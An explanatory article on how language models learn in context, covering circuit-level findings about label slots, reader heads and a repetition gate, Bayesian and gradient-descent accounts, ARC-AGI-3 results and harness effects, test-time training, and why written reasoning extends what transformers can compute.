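Gao and Gao studied three base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions: Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They found that the models build a small memory inside the prompt, with one slot for each demonstration. The slot is the residual stream at the label token. It holds a value (the identity of the label) and a key (the class of the sentence before the label). In the opening example, the slot at the first "bar" holds the value "bar" and the key "unpleasant".

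The value comes from the label token itself, and the key comes from the sentence. About 20 writer heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to the words of its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream as the key. At the final arrow, about 90 reader heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match. The reader heads work like induction heads, except that they match on a sentence's class instead of a token.

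Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one kind of change to show that the key and the value are separate. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The table shows how far the margin in Qwen3-4B moved when they changed the prompt, and when they patched in only the keys or only the values for eight strong readers at the label tokens.

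| Change to the prompt | Whole prompt changed (nats) | Only the eight readers' values patched | Only the eight readers' keys patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foo and bar exchanged everywhere | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| One sentence replaced by another of the same class | +0.08 | at most 0.06 in either direction | at most 0.06 in either direction |

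Exchanging the labels affects the answer through the values, while changing a sentence's class affects it through the keys. The eight reader heads carry only part of either effect. The values in all heads of layers 21 to 29 carried 86 percent of the effect of exchanging the labels, while random sets of heads moved the margin by 0.03 nats or less. In the control for the keys (last row), replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly moved the answer, so the slot passes on little about the sentence besides its class.

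Gao and Gao also reproduced the −7.18 in the first row exactly by patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, but they do not count this result as evidence. Two prompts that differ only at certain tokens must produce the same answer once everything at those tokens is the same, even in a network with random weights. Only the partial patches give evidence about what the model has learned.

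The memory works only for classes that the model can already recognize. The models never learned to attach labels to rules such as the third letter of a word or certain patterns of digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, and the residual stream at the arrow did not represent those classes in a simple form. When Gao and Gao wrote a usable class signal into both the slots and the question by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 percent. Writing it into only one of the two had almost no effect.

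### How the readers divide their attention

A reader's attention is an ordinary softmax, so Gao and Gao could write down how much of it should go to the matching slots. Let N be the number of demonstrations and n the number whose class matches the new sentence. Set the score of a non-matching slot to 0, so that it adds e^0 = 1 to the softmax total, and let L be the score of a matching slot. Everything else in the prompt adds a fixed amount r, which includes the attention sink at the first token. Then

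share on matching slots = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r)

With the invented values L = 3 and r = 60, twelve demonstrations in two classes give n = 6, and the reader places 65 percent of its attention on the matching slots. If the same twelve demonstrations cover six classes, n is 2 and the share falls to 36 percent.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula reproduced the measured shares to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and for 124 of 125 in Llama. It also transferred to prompts with only one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama.

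The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13. Gao and Gao had required a median error below 0.07. The formula predicts that more matching slots attract more attention in total. With the invented constants above, going from six matching slots to nine should raise their share from 65 to 72 percent. In the real models, each head gives the sink a nearly constant share and divides a nearly constant amount among the matching slots. One reader in Qwen3-4B placed 18 percent of its attention on six matching slots and 19 percent on nine, so each slot's share fell from 3 percent to about 2. Gao and Gao can describe this fixed budget but not explain it. Because the constants stop working between twelve and eighteen demonstrations, they can't be used to predict what the readers do in a million-token window, which has room for tens of thousands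 of short demonstrations.

### The gate that opens when a label repeats

Gao and Gao point out that few texts contain demonstrations, so a model that always read this memory would make many mistakes. They noticed that the models rarely used the memory until some label had occurred at least twice. The model gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. A label that occurs only once still works if other labels in the prompt repeat.

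The signal for this is a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow, a fixed pattern of numbers whose strength can vary. In Qwen3-4B its strength is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Sixteen attention heads in the early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of it, and other heads carry the result to the arrow. Ablating the sixteen heads lowered the signal from +18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The sixteen heads therefore account for about half of the gap between +18 and −21, and the source of the other half is unknown.

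The gate works mainly by lowering the readers' scores for the attention sink. When no label repeats, the sink gets the largest share of attention. One reader then places 91 percent of its attention on the first token and copies nothing useful. Adding the gate signal to such a prompt lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, compared with at most 0.2 nats for a random direction of the same size. In the invented example, if the sink supplied all of r, raising its score by 3 nats would cut the matching slots' share of attention from 65 to 9 percent.

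This route explains only part of the gate's effect on the answer. Gao and Gao ablated the sixteen heads in prompts without repeated labels, then added the gate signal back. The margin was then 0.58 nats above the intact model's. When they removed the signal from the inputs that 20 readers use to form their queries, 0.43 nats of that difference remained. Across their tests, a quarter to a third of the effect passes through those queries, and the rest takes paths they have not identified.

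To find out why training would produce a gate, they also trained a small model of 3.4 million parameters from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. When the answer in prompts with unrepeated labels could be looked up, the model developed slots and readers but no gate. They then changed the training data so that the answer in those prompts was unpredictable and looking it up never helped. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they did not.

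### Heads that push against the latest label

In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads in the later layers, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Ablating them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Ablating 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating random heads changed it by 0.02.

The brakes seem to correct a bias toward recent demonstrations. The readers score the last slot 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first, and without the brakes the model is biased toward whichever label came last. In the opening example the last label is foo, so the bias would push toward the wrong answer. With the brakes in place, shuffling the demonstrations does not change the average margin, but it still moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. Gao and Gao expected further training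 on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, but they did not change, so their origin remains unclear.

No single reader or brake is essential. In Qwen3-4B, the largest effect of ablating any one reader was 0.09 nats. This is partly because no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 main readers, the effect was 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reversed only about half of that effect, so the other readers evidently carry information that these three lack.

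### How complete the circuit is

To test whether they had found all the parts, Gao and Gao kept only the 79 heads they had identified at the final arrow and replaced every other head's output there with its output on a different prompt. Qwen3-4B kept about 60 percent of its margin, while keeping a random set of similar size left almost none. They then added 110 heads that matter mostly when the labels are ordinary words. Together, these 189 of the model's 1,152 heads gave a larger margin than the whole model, because many of the other heads reduce it.

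The test covers only how the model reads the slots, since the slots came from the intact network. The result also depends on the choice of replacement. In an early version, Gao and Gao took the replacements from prompts with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. On one set of prompts, the 79 heads seemed to do better than the whole model by 0.49 nats. With properly matched prompts, they did worse by 0.28 nats.

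The main parts appeared in all three models, but their strength varied. Llama gave some label on 67 percent of prompts where no label repeated, against 10 percent for Qwen3-4B, so Llama's gate is much weaker. Patching in the output of 20 readers from a prompt with the classes flipped reproduced about 60 percent of the effect in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Ablating the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the answer as predicted only in Qwen3-4B.

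Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had readers, brakes and a gate, but the balance between them changed with size. One test used real words as labels for the wrong class, such as "food" after sentences about animals. The smallest model was split between the demonstrations and the words' meaning, with a margin of −0.03 nats, while the largest followed the demonstrations by 1.05 nats. The original 189 heads also accounted for most of the demonstrations' effect in the version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions.

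Gao and Gao's account covers short sentences, mostly with two classes, and with at most twelve demonstrations apart from the failed test with eighteen. They did not study how a model uses instructions, tool results or its own earlier output, which make up most of an agent's context. The models they analyzed are also far smaller than the leading models of December 2026.

### Looking up and recognizing

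Gao and Gao describe a lookup, with no step that resembles the gradient descent some theories propose. Function vectors suggest instead that the context identifies a task the model already knows. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) showed in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that both mechanisms can arise in the same small network, using two-layer models trained from scratch. They trained the models on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities over ten symbols, and the researchers varied how many chains a model saw in training.

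A model can predict a sequence generated by a Markov chain either by counting what occurs in the context, which works for chains it has never seen, or by recognizing one of its training chains and using a table stored in its weights. Either method can rely on how often single symbols occur or on which symbols follow one another. Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of the four resulting strategies.

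| Information from the context | Works for new chains | Works only for training chains |
|---|---|---|
| How often each symbol occurs | Averages over the context and predicts the common symbols, whatever the current symbol is | Uses the average to recognize the chain, then looks up the current symbol in the stored table |
| Which symbols follow one another | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next | Encodes each neighboring pair, averages the codes into a task vector, and decodes it together with the current symbol |

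The induction circuit and the task-vector circuit both begin with a head that attends to the previous symbol. In the next layer, the induction head attends only to places that match the current symbol, while the task-vector circuit spreads its attention over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the task vector's role by patching, replacing the vector from one chain with the vector from another. The model then predicted according to the second chain's table, although the sequence in its context still came from the first.

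The number of chains in the training data determined which circuit the model came to rely on. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorizing them. Models trained on more chains first developed an induction head, then drifted toward memorizing if the number was below about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between the circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal and leaves less for the other. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled this threshold. Labeling each sequence with its chain, which makes memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold.

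These networks have two layers and ten symbols, so the numbers do not apply to language models. The distinction between familiar and new chains still helps in interpreting the earlier results. An antonym prompt resembles a familiar chain, while a foo and bar prompt resembles a new one, for which the model has to use the context. However, Gibson and colleagues found that a circuit of the task-vector type can handle new chains under some designs. A task vector in a large model therefore does not prove that the model has only recognized a task it already knew.

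## What kind of learning happens in context, and how far it goes

Knowing which attention heads carry a label to the answer does not explain what the model as a whole computes from its demonstrations, and researchers have proposed two general accounts of this. In the Bayesian account, the model uses the prompt to infer which task from its training data it faces. In the gradient-descent account, the forward pass performs the same computation as a short training run on the demonstrations, without changing the weights. The difference matters because the Bayesian account, taken strictly, limits in-context learning to tasks in the training data.

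### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A Wikipedia biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognizes a biography from its first lines predicts the later ones better, so training rewards inferring the hidden pattern behind a document, which Xie and colleagues call its concept. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was" calls for the same inference, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In symbols:

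p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The learning happens in the last factor. Suppose that 1 document in 100 follows the name-to-nationality pattern, and that each demonstration is five times as likely under that pattern as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by 5. The probability of the right concept is 5 percent after one demonstration, 20 percent after two, 56 percent after three and 99 percent after six, when the other terms in the sum hardly matter.

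Real prompts complicate this because they don't look like training documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump counts as evidence against the right concept. If a jump is three times less likely under the right concept than under the others, each demonstration multiplies the odds by only 5/3. If it is six times less likely, more demonstrations make the model more confident in the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's prediction becomes the best possible as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the concept than the mismatch takes away. Even when this condition fails, the expected error falls as the individual demonstrations get longer, so both the wording of the inputs and the labels help.

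The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on an unseen state that changes from word to word with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among the training concepts. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small synthetic dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context. Larger models learned in context better than smaller ones even when they predicted the training data no better, which the theory does not explain.

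The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023, later updated to cover work from 2024) describes several attempts to relax these assumptions. One bounds the prediction error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of candidate tasks and τ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the logarithm, so a context twice as long gives the same bound. A model can therefore learn a very large number of tasks and still identify the right one from a short prompt.

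The weak point of the Bayesian account is its assumption that the concept was already in the training data, since nobody wrote documents that pair unpleasant sentences with "bar". The relevant concept could be broader, such as "a list that labels items consistently", but then the model still has to find out which label goes with which kind of item, and the account has to count every possible labeling as a concept. However, Gao and Gao's finding that small models never learned to label words by their third letter fits the account well, if those models had no concept for such a rule.

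### Gradient descent in a forward pass

Gradient descent is the usual method of training. It computes how the error changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Take the simplest model, which predicts ŷ = w·x, and fit it to a few demonstrations (x_i, y_i) by minimizing the squared error:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

The gradient is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 this is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. For a new input x_q, the prediction is then

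ŷ_q = η Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

This is an attention head without the softmax, called linear attention. The new input supplies the query, each x_i is a key, each y_i is a value, and the head sums the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and the query 3, the sum is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which fits the rule "double the input".

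One step is enough here only because 0.2 is the ideal step size for these two points. With 0.1, the prediction is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. A network can take these extra steps in later layers, each working on the errors that remain after the previous one.

Two studies from 2022 tested whether trained networks do anything like this. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on lists of points from random linear functions. The transformers' predictions closely matched those of standard regression methods, and the method that matched best depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that a single layer of linear attention trained on such problems computes almost exactly the same result as one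 step of gradient descent.

It is much less clear whether this applies to language models. Both studies trained networks only on regression problems, for which imitating regression is the best possible solution, while language models train on text. Language models also use a softmax in their attention, which changes the arithmetic. In the example above, the scores are 3 and 6, which softmax turns into weights of 0.05 and 0.95. A head that copies the labels with these weights returns 3.9. It can never return more than 4, because it averages the labels it has seen, so the rest of the network would have to make up the difference.

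The sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, but shuffling them often changed the margin in Gao and Gao's experiments. Xie and colleagues saw sensitivity to order in their synthetic experiments too. The derivation also assumes that each input and its label sit together in one token. In a text prompt they are separate, and the writer heads described earlier first have to bring them together.

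### Where the two accounts meet

For linear regression, the two accounts can give the same answer. Ridge regression adds a penalty of ½λw² to the error, which changes the fitted slope in the example from 10/5 to 10/(5 + λ). With λ = 1, the slope is 1.67 and the prediction for 3 is 5. A Bayesian would give the same answer on average if they believed, before seeing the two points, that slopes near zero were the most likely and that the points contained some noise. So a network that has learned to do regression well behaves like a Bayesian about slopes, whichever procedure it uses.

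Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) generalize the connection in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, proving that two ways of adapting a model to a context both amount to kernel ridge regression. One adjusts the model's parameters, and the other keeps them fixed while the context changes the computation. Kernel regression replaces the dot product x_i·x_q with another measure of similarity, so it can fit curves as well as lines. The proof assumes squared error, fixed features and a linear last step. A language model meets none of these conditions exactly, since its training minimizes a different error and its layers recompute the features for every context.

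Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google took a different approach in *Learning without Training* (July 2025). They showed that a context has the same effect on the model's output as a change to the weights. Let a be the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward network at the last token when the demonstrations are absent, and b the vector when they are present. The network first multiplies its input by a matrix W. The output for a becomes the output for b if one adds to W the matrix

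ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / |a|²

For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, if W = 2, a = 1 and b = 3, the change is 4, and (2 + 4) × 1 = 2 × 3.

This result holds for actual transformer layers, which answers part of the objection about regression. But it is an identity, so like Gao and Gao's complete patch, it would also hold for a network with random weights. ΔW also depends on a, so it differs for every question and every token the model writes, and no single weight change holds what the model has learned. Nor does ΔW have to reduce any error. Dherin and colleagues did find a resemblance to gradient descent in an experiment, but again with a small transformer trained on linear regression.

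The evidence favors explaining in-context learning in pretrained language models as a combination of recognizing known tasks and looking up labels by their class. Research on the gradient-descent account has shown what attention can compute when training requires it, but there is little direct evidence for that account in models trained on text.

### Why the ability appears, and why it can fade

In-context learning is a by-product of training on next-token prediction, and a model can often reduce its error by memorizing instead. Gibson and colleagues trained small networks that either memorized their training chains or learned to count within the context. They explain that networks tend to end up memorizing because it gives a lower error on the training data. A model that only has to recognize which known chain it is reading needs fewer symbols to predict well than one that has to estimate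 every probability from scratch.

The counting circuit appeared after about the same amount of training regardless of the number of chains, as long as there were enough of them. The time it lasted before memorization replaced it grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the number of chains and a threshold of about 7,000. By that rule, a model trained on 5,250 chains keeps the circuit four times as long as one trained on 3,500. Above the threshold, the network cannot store the chains reliably, so the circuit stays.

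Aaditya Singh and colleagues had reported such fading in 2023, and traced its cause in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They trained small transformers on sequences with two labeled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label. Early in training, the models copied the label of the matching image. Later they relied on associations between characters and labels stored in the weights, and used the context only to narrow down the candidate labels. The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of the network. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning appears at all because of this sharing, since the faster strategy can use components of the slower one while the slower one is still developing.

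Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analyze the same competition mathematically in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. For a family of tasks that includes copying and chained lookups, they prove that training can confine the weights of an attention-only transformer to a small subspace, so that a handful of numbers, rather than millions, describe how the weights change. In these tasks, common tokens come in fixed pairs that a model can memorize, while rare tokens have no partner, so the model must rely on the context. The statistics of the data therefore determine which kind of learning prevails. When several in-context circuits could solve the task, the random starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

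In-context learning has shown less sign of fading in large language models. In the 34 models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the measure of in-context learning stayed flat after its jump. This would be expected if ordinary text, with its many new names and one-off facts, corresponds to a number of chains far above the threshold.

### From a few demonstrations to thousands

Windows of a million tokens made it possible to put a whole training set in the prompt instead of a handful of demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. Performance rose on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little training data, as the number of demonstrations grew from a few to hundreds or thousands. Many demonstrations could also override associations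 learned in training. When the researchers swapped the labels in a sentiment task, so that positive statements were labeled negative and vice versa, the model did poorly with a few demonstrations but came close to its normal accuracy with many.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the Bayesian account. If every demonstration multiplies the odds by 5, a task a thousand times rarer in the training data needs only about four more demonstrations. For improvement to continue over hundreds of demonstrations, each one would have to move the odds by a few percent at most. At 5 percent, the rarer task would need 142 more. The alternative is that the model identifies the task and also refines its estimate of details such as vocabulary or the boundary between two classes, as regression would.

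More demonstrations helped much less when a task had many possible labels. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (Tianle Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on classification tasks with 28 to 174 labels, where a prompt needs thousands of tokens to show each label even once. Models did reasonably well on the easier tasks, but most scored near zero on the one with 174 labels. They also tended to favor labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. The models date from early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty follows from how heads divide their attention, since with so many labels only a few demonstrations match any question.

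### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unknown game

An agent usually has to learn from the results of its own actions, without worked examples. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this directly. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so it has to work out how the objects behave and what the goal is, then plan a route to it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

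The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowledge from training helps as little as possible, and they included only games that at least two of ten untrained people had completed. The score rewards learning quickly:

score for a level = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the agent needed)²

If people need 20 actions to finish a level, an agent that takes 25 gets 64 percent and one that takes 40 gets 25 percent. The foundation stops an agent at five times the human number, when finishing the level would earn only 4 percent. The formula limits the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and fails on the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent.

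When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. Part of this rise came from how the harness handles the context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had demonstrated this effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves but not why it had made them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens. The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference came from how much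 of the model's earlier conclusions remained in the context.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for Astra on games that are not public. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories. The table shows four of the six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

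| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but in the standard harness a little private reasoning is worse than none. This is probably because a model without private reasoning has to think in its reply, and the prompt for these tests includes the line "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." At the low setting, some of the thinking goes into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

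With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on the game's positions, rules and next steps in a shorthand that it made up as it played, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This looks more like building a model of an unfamiliar system than like picking out a familiar task.

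Other leading models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models score far lower, with 5.81 for the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 2.82 for Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek's model can also take in about a million tokens, so window size does not explain the gap, though the harness may explain some of it. The harness still makes a large difference to the best models' scores. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3.

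How much of this is learning within the session depends on what the models had practiced before. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that companies weakened the two earlier versions of the test, whose tasks are static grids, by training on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the test's usual numbering of colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. ARC Prize therefore made the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones. Practice on invented games could still teach a model how to explore games in general. In Bayesian terms, it would widen the family of concepts the model can recognize, but the model would still have to get the rules of a particular game from the context. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most work people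 would give an agent.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

A developer can give a model new facts by putting them in its context or by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on texts that contain the facts. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), using made-up facts that the model could not have known. Overall, the model drew more kinds of inference from the facts when they were in its context than when it had been fine-tuned on them.

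Reversals are the clearest case. Suppose a text states that Vessa Holm directed *The Tin Orchard*. Fine-tuning on this sentence trains the model to produce the title after the name, but not the name after the title, so the model may fail when asked who directed *The Tin Orchard*. Owain Evans and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse in 2023. The problem is much smaller when the sentence is in the context, because the model can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence, where the residual stream can hold the name that came before it. Fine-tuning also did poorly on conclusions that need two facts from separate documents.

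Lampinen and colleagues then combined the methods by putting the facts in the context, having a model write down what follows from them, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning texts. The fine-tuned model then generalized much better. The general pattern also had exceptions, since fine-tuning could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. The comparison covers sets of facts small enough to fit in the window, so it does not show which method is better for a collection the size of a library.

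### Learning that outlasts the context

A model loses what it learned in context when that context ends. After working out all six levels of a game, it starts the next session with the same weights and has to find out again what the keys do. Agents get around this by saving notes outside the window, which works for anything they can put into words. In Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, an agent built on an open model records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and rereads them when a new context window begins. The agent reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest without any training on the test games.

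Test-time training changes the model's weights, usually in a temporary copy, by taking gradient steps on the examples that come with a question before answering it. With three solved examples, the system can hide each answer in turn and train the model to produce it from the other two, which gives three practice problems. Rotating the grids or exchanging their colors produces many more. Taking gradient steps requires much more computation than a forward pass, which imitates them according to the gradient-descent account.

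The method worked well on the earlier, static versions of ARC, where a puzzle consists of a few pairs of input and output grids. It was the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5 percent on the secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with a system that included it, scoring 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* took the method to an extreme by training a small transformer from scratch at test time. The training data were the example pairs from the practice and test puzzles, without the test answers. The only component specific to each puzzle was a learned vector. The whole run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

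Models with fixed weights have since surpassed these results. The leading models score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. On tasks that last a few hours and fit into the context window with occasional summaries, current models seem to lose little by not updating their weights. Test-time training would matter more for an agent that works in one company for a year and picks up skills that are hard to write down. Saving the updated weights would carry those skills into every later session without using any of the context window.

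A provider can now serve thousands of customers with one set of weights, but agents that updated their weights as they worked would each need a separate set, or at least a separate set of changes. Each update would also make the saved keys and values out of date, because the model computed them with the old weights. The provider would then have to process the agent's whole context again or accept a mismatch between the cache and the updated model.

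## Why intermediate steps have to be written down

A model that reasons in text before it answers gets more computation, because each token it writes adds a forward pass. The text also stores intermediate results where later passes can read them. A model that has to answer at once has only the layers of one pass, which may be too few for a long chain of steps that depend on one another.

### Following ten pointers

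Take a table of pointers and the question of where ten arrows lead from A:

```
A→H  B→K  C→F  D→L  E→B  F→J
G→D  H→C  I→G  J→E  K→I  L→A
```

The path is H, C, F, J, E, B, K, I, G, D, so the answer is D.

If the model has to answer immediately, one attention head can find the entry that starts with A and copy H into the residual stream. The next lookup needs a query for H, which no head in the same layer can form, because all heads in a layer read the residual stream as it was before the layer began. The second lookup therefore has to happen in a later layer, and ten lookups in a row need ten layers. A model with 60 layers can do ten if training has put a suitable head in each of ten layers, but it can't do a hundred.

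In principle, the model can take a shortcut by joining neighboring arrows in parallel, turning A→H and H→C into A→C. Joining the results gives jumps of four arrows, then eight, so four rounds are enough for ten arrows. But the model has to do this for the whole table, and it has to learn the method during training.

If the model can write out intermediate steps, it writes H first. H then enters the next pass at the bottom layer like any other token, and one lookup gives C. Each arrow takes one written token and one simple lookup, so ten arrows take ten tokens and a hundred take a hundred, with no extra layers.

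H would be less useful if it were not written down, because the key-value cache keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens only at the layers where they arose. If H first appears in layer 20, later tokens can read it only from layer 21 upward. Each further step that depends on it uses up more layers, until none remain. In a standard transformer, a result from the upper layers can get back to the first layer only as a written token.

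### What the theory proves

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dependent steps a transformer can compute in one pass. The task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small transformers that could not write anything down tracked about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, however long the series was. They can track more than one rotation per layer because they combine neighboring rotations in parallel. The researchers supplied the correct orientation after every rotation during training, so a weak training signal does not explain the limit.

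The theoretical results apply to transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. They compare these transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, so these circuits can count. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states.

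A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes with the number of tokens the model may write before answering.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with working space proportional to log n; no known problem where these steps help |
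| About n | Any finite-state machine, among other problems |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for school mathematics. A transformer of fixed depth cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. If it writes out its steps, five layers with five heads each are enough for arithmetic of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, because each written token can in effect record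 the output of one gate.

These proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The impossibility results for arithmetic and finite-state machines depend on an unproven conjecture, that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1. It is widely believed.
- Merrill and Sabharwal and Feng and colleagues let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues keep it constant, which makes the model without written steps weaker still, since it then cannot even take a majority vote over a long input.
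- Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use idealized attention, in which a head spreads its weight evenly over some tokens and ignores the others. They also need a small change to how each layer normalizes its input.
- The positive results show that suitable weights exist, without showing that training finds them.
- The limits hold for sufficiently long inputs, so they do not give the length at which a particular model fails.

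### Erasing the reasoning of trained models

The theorems of He and colleagues apply to any transformer, however it was trained. If a model's written reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on it, the model's accuracy cannot exceed what a fixed number of passes could reach. In the rotation task, models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of every length up to 128. With filler in place of that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, against 1.7 percent for guessing. Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute with, but they carry no information from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

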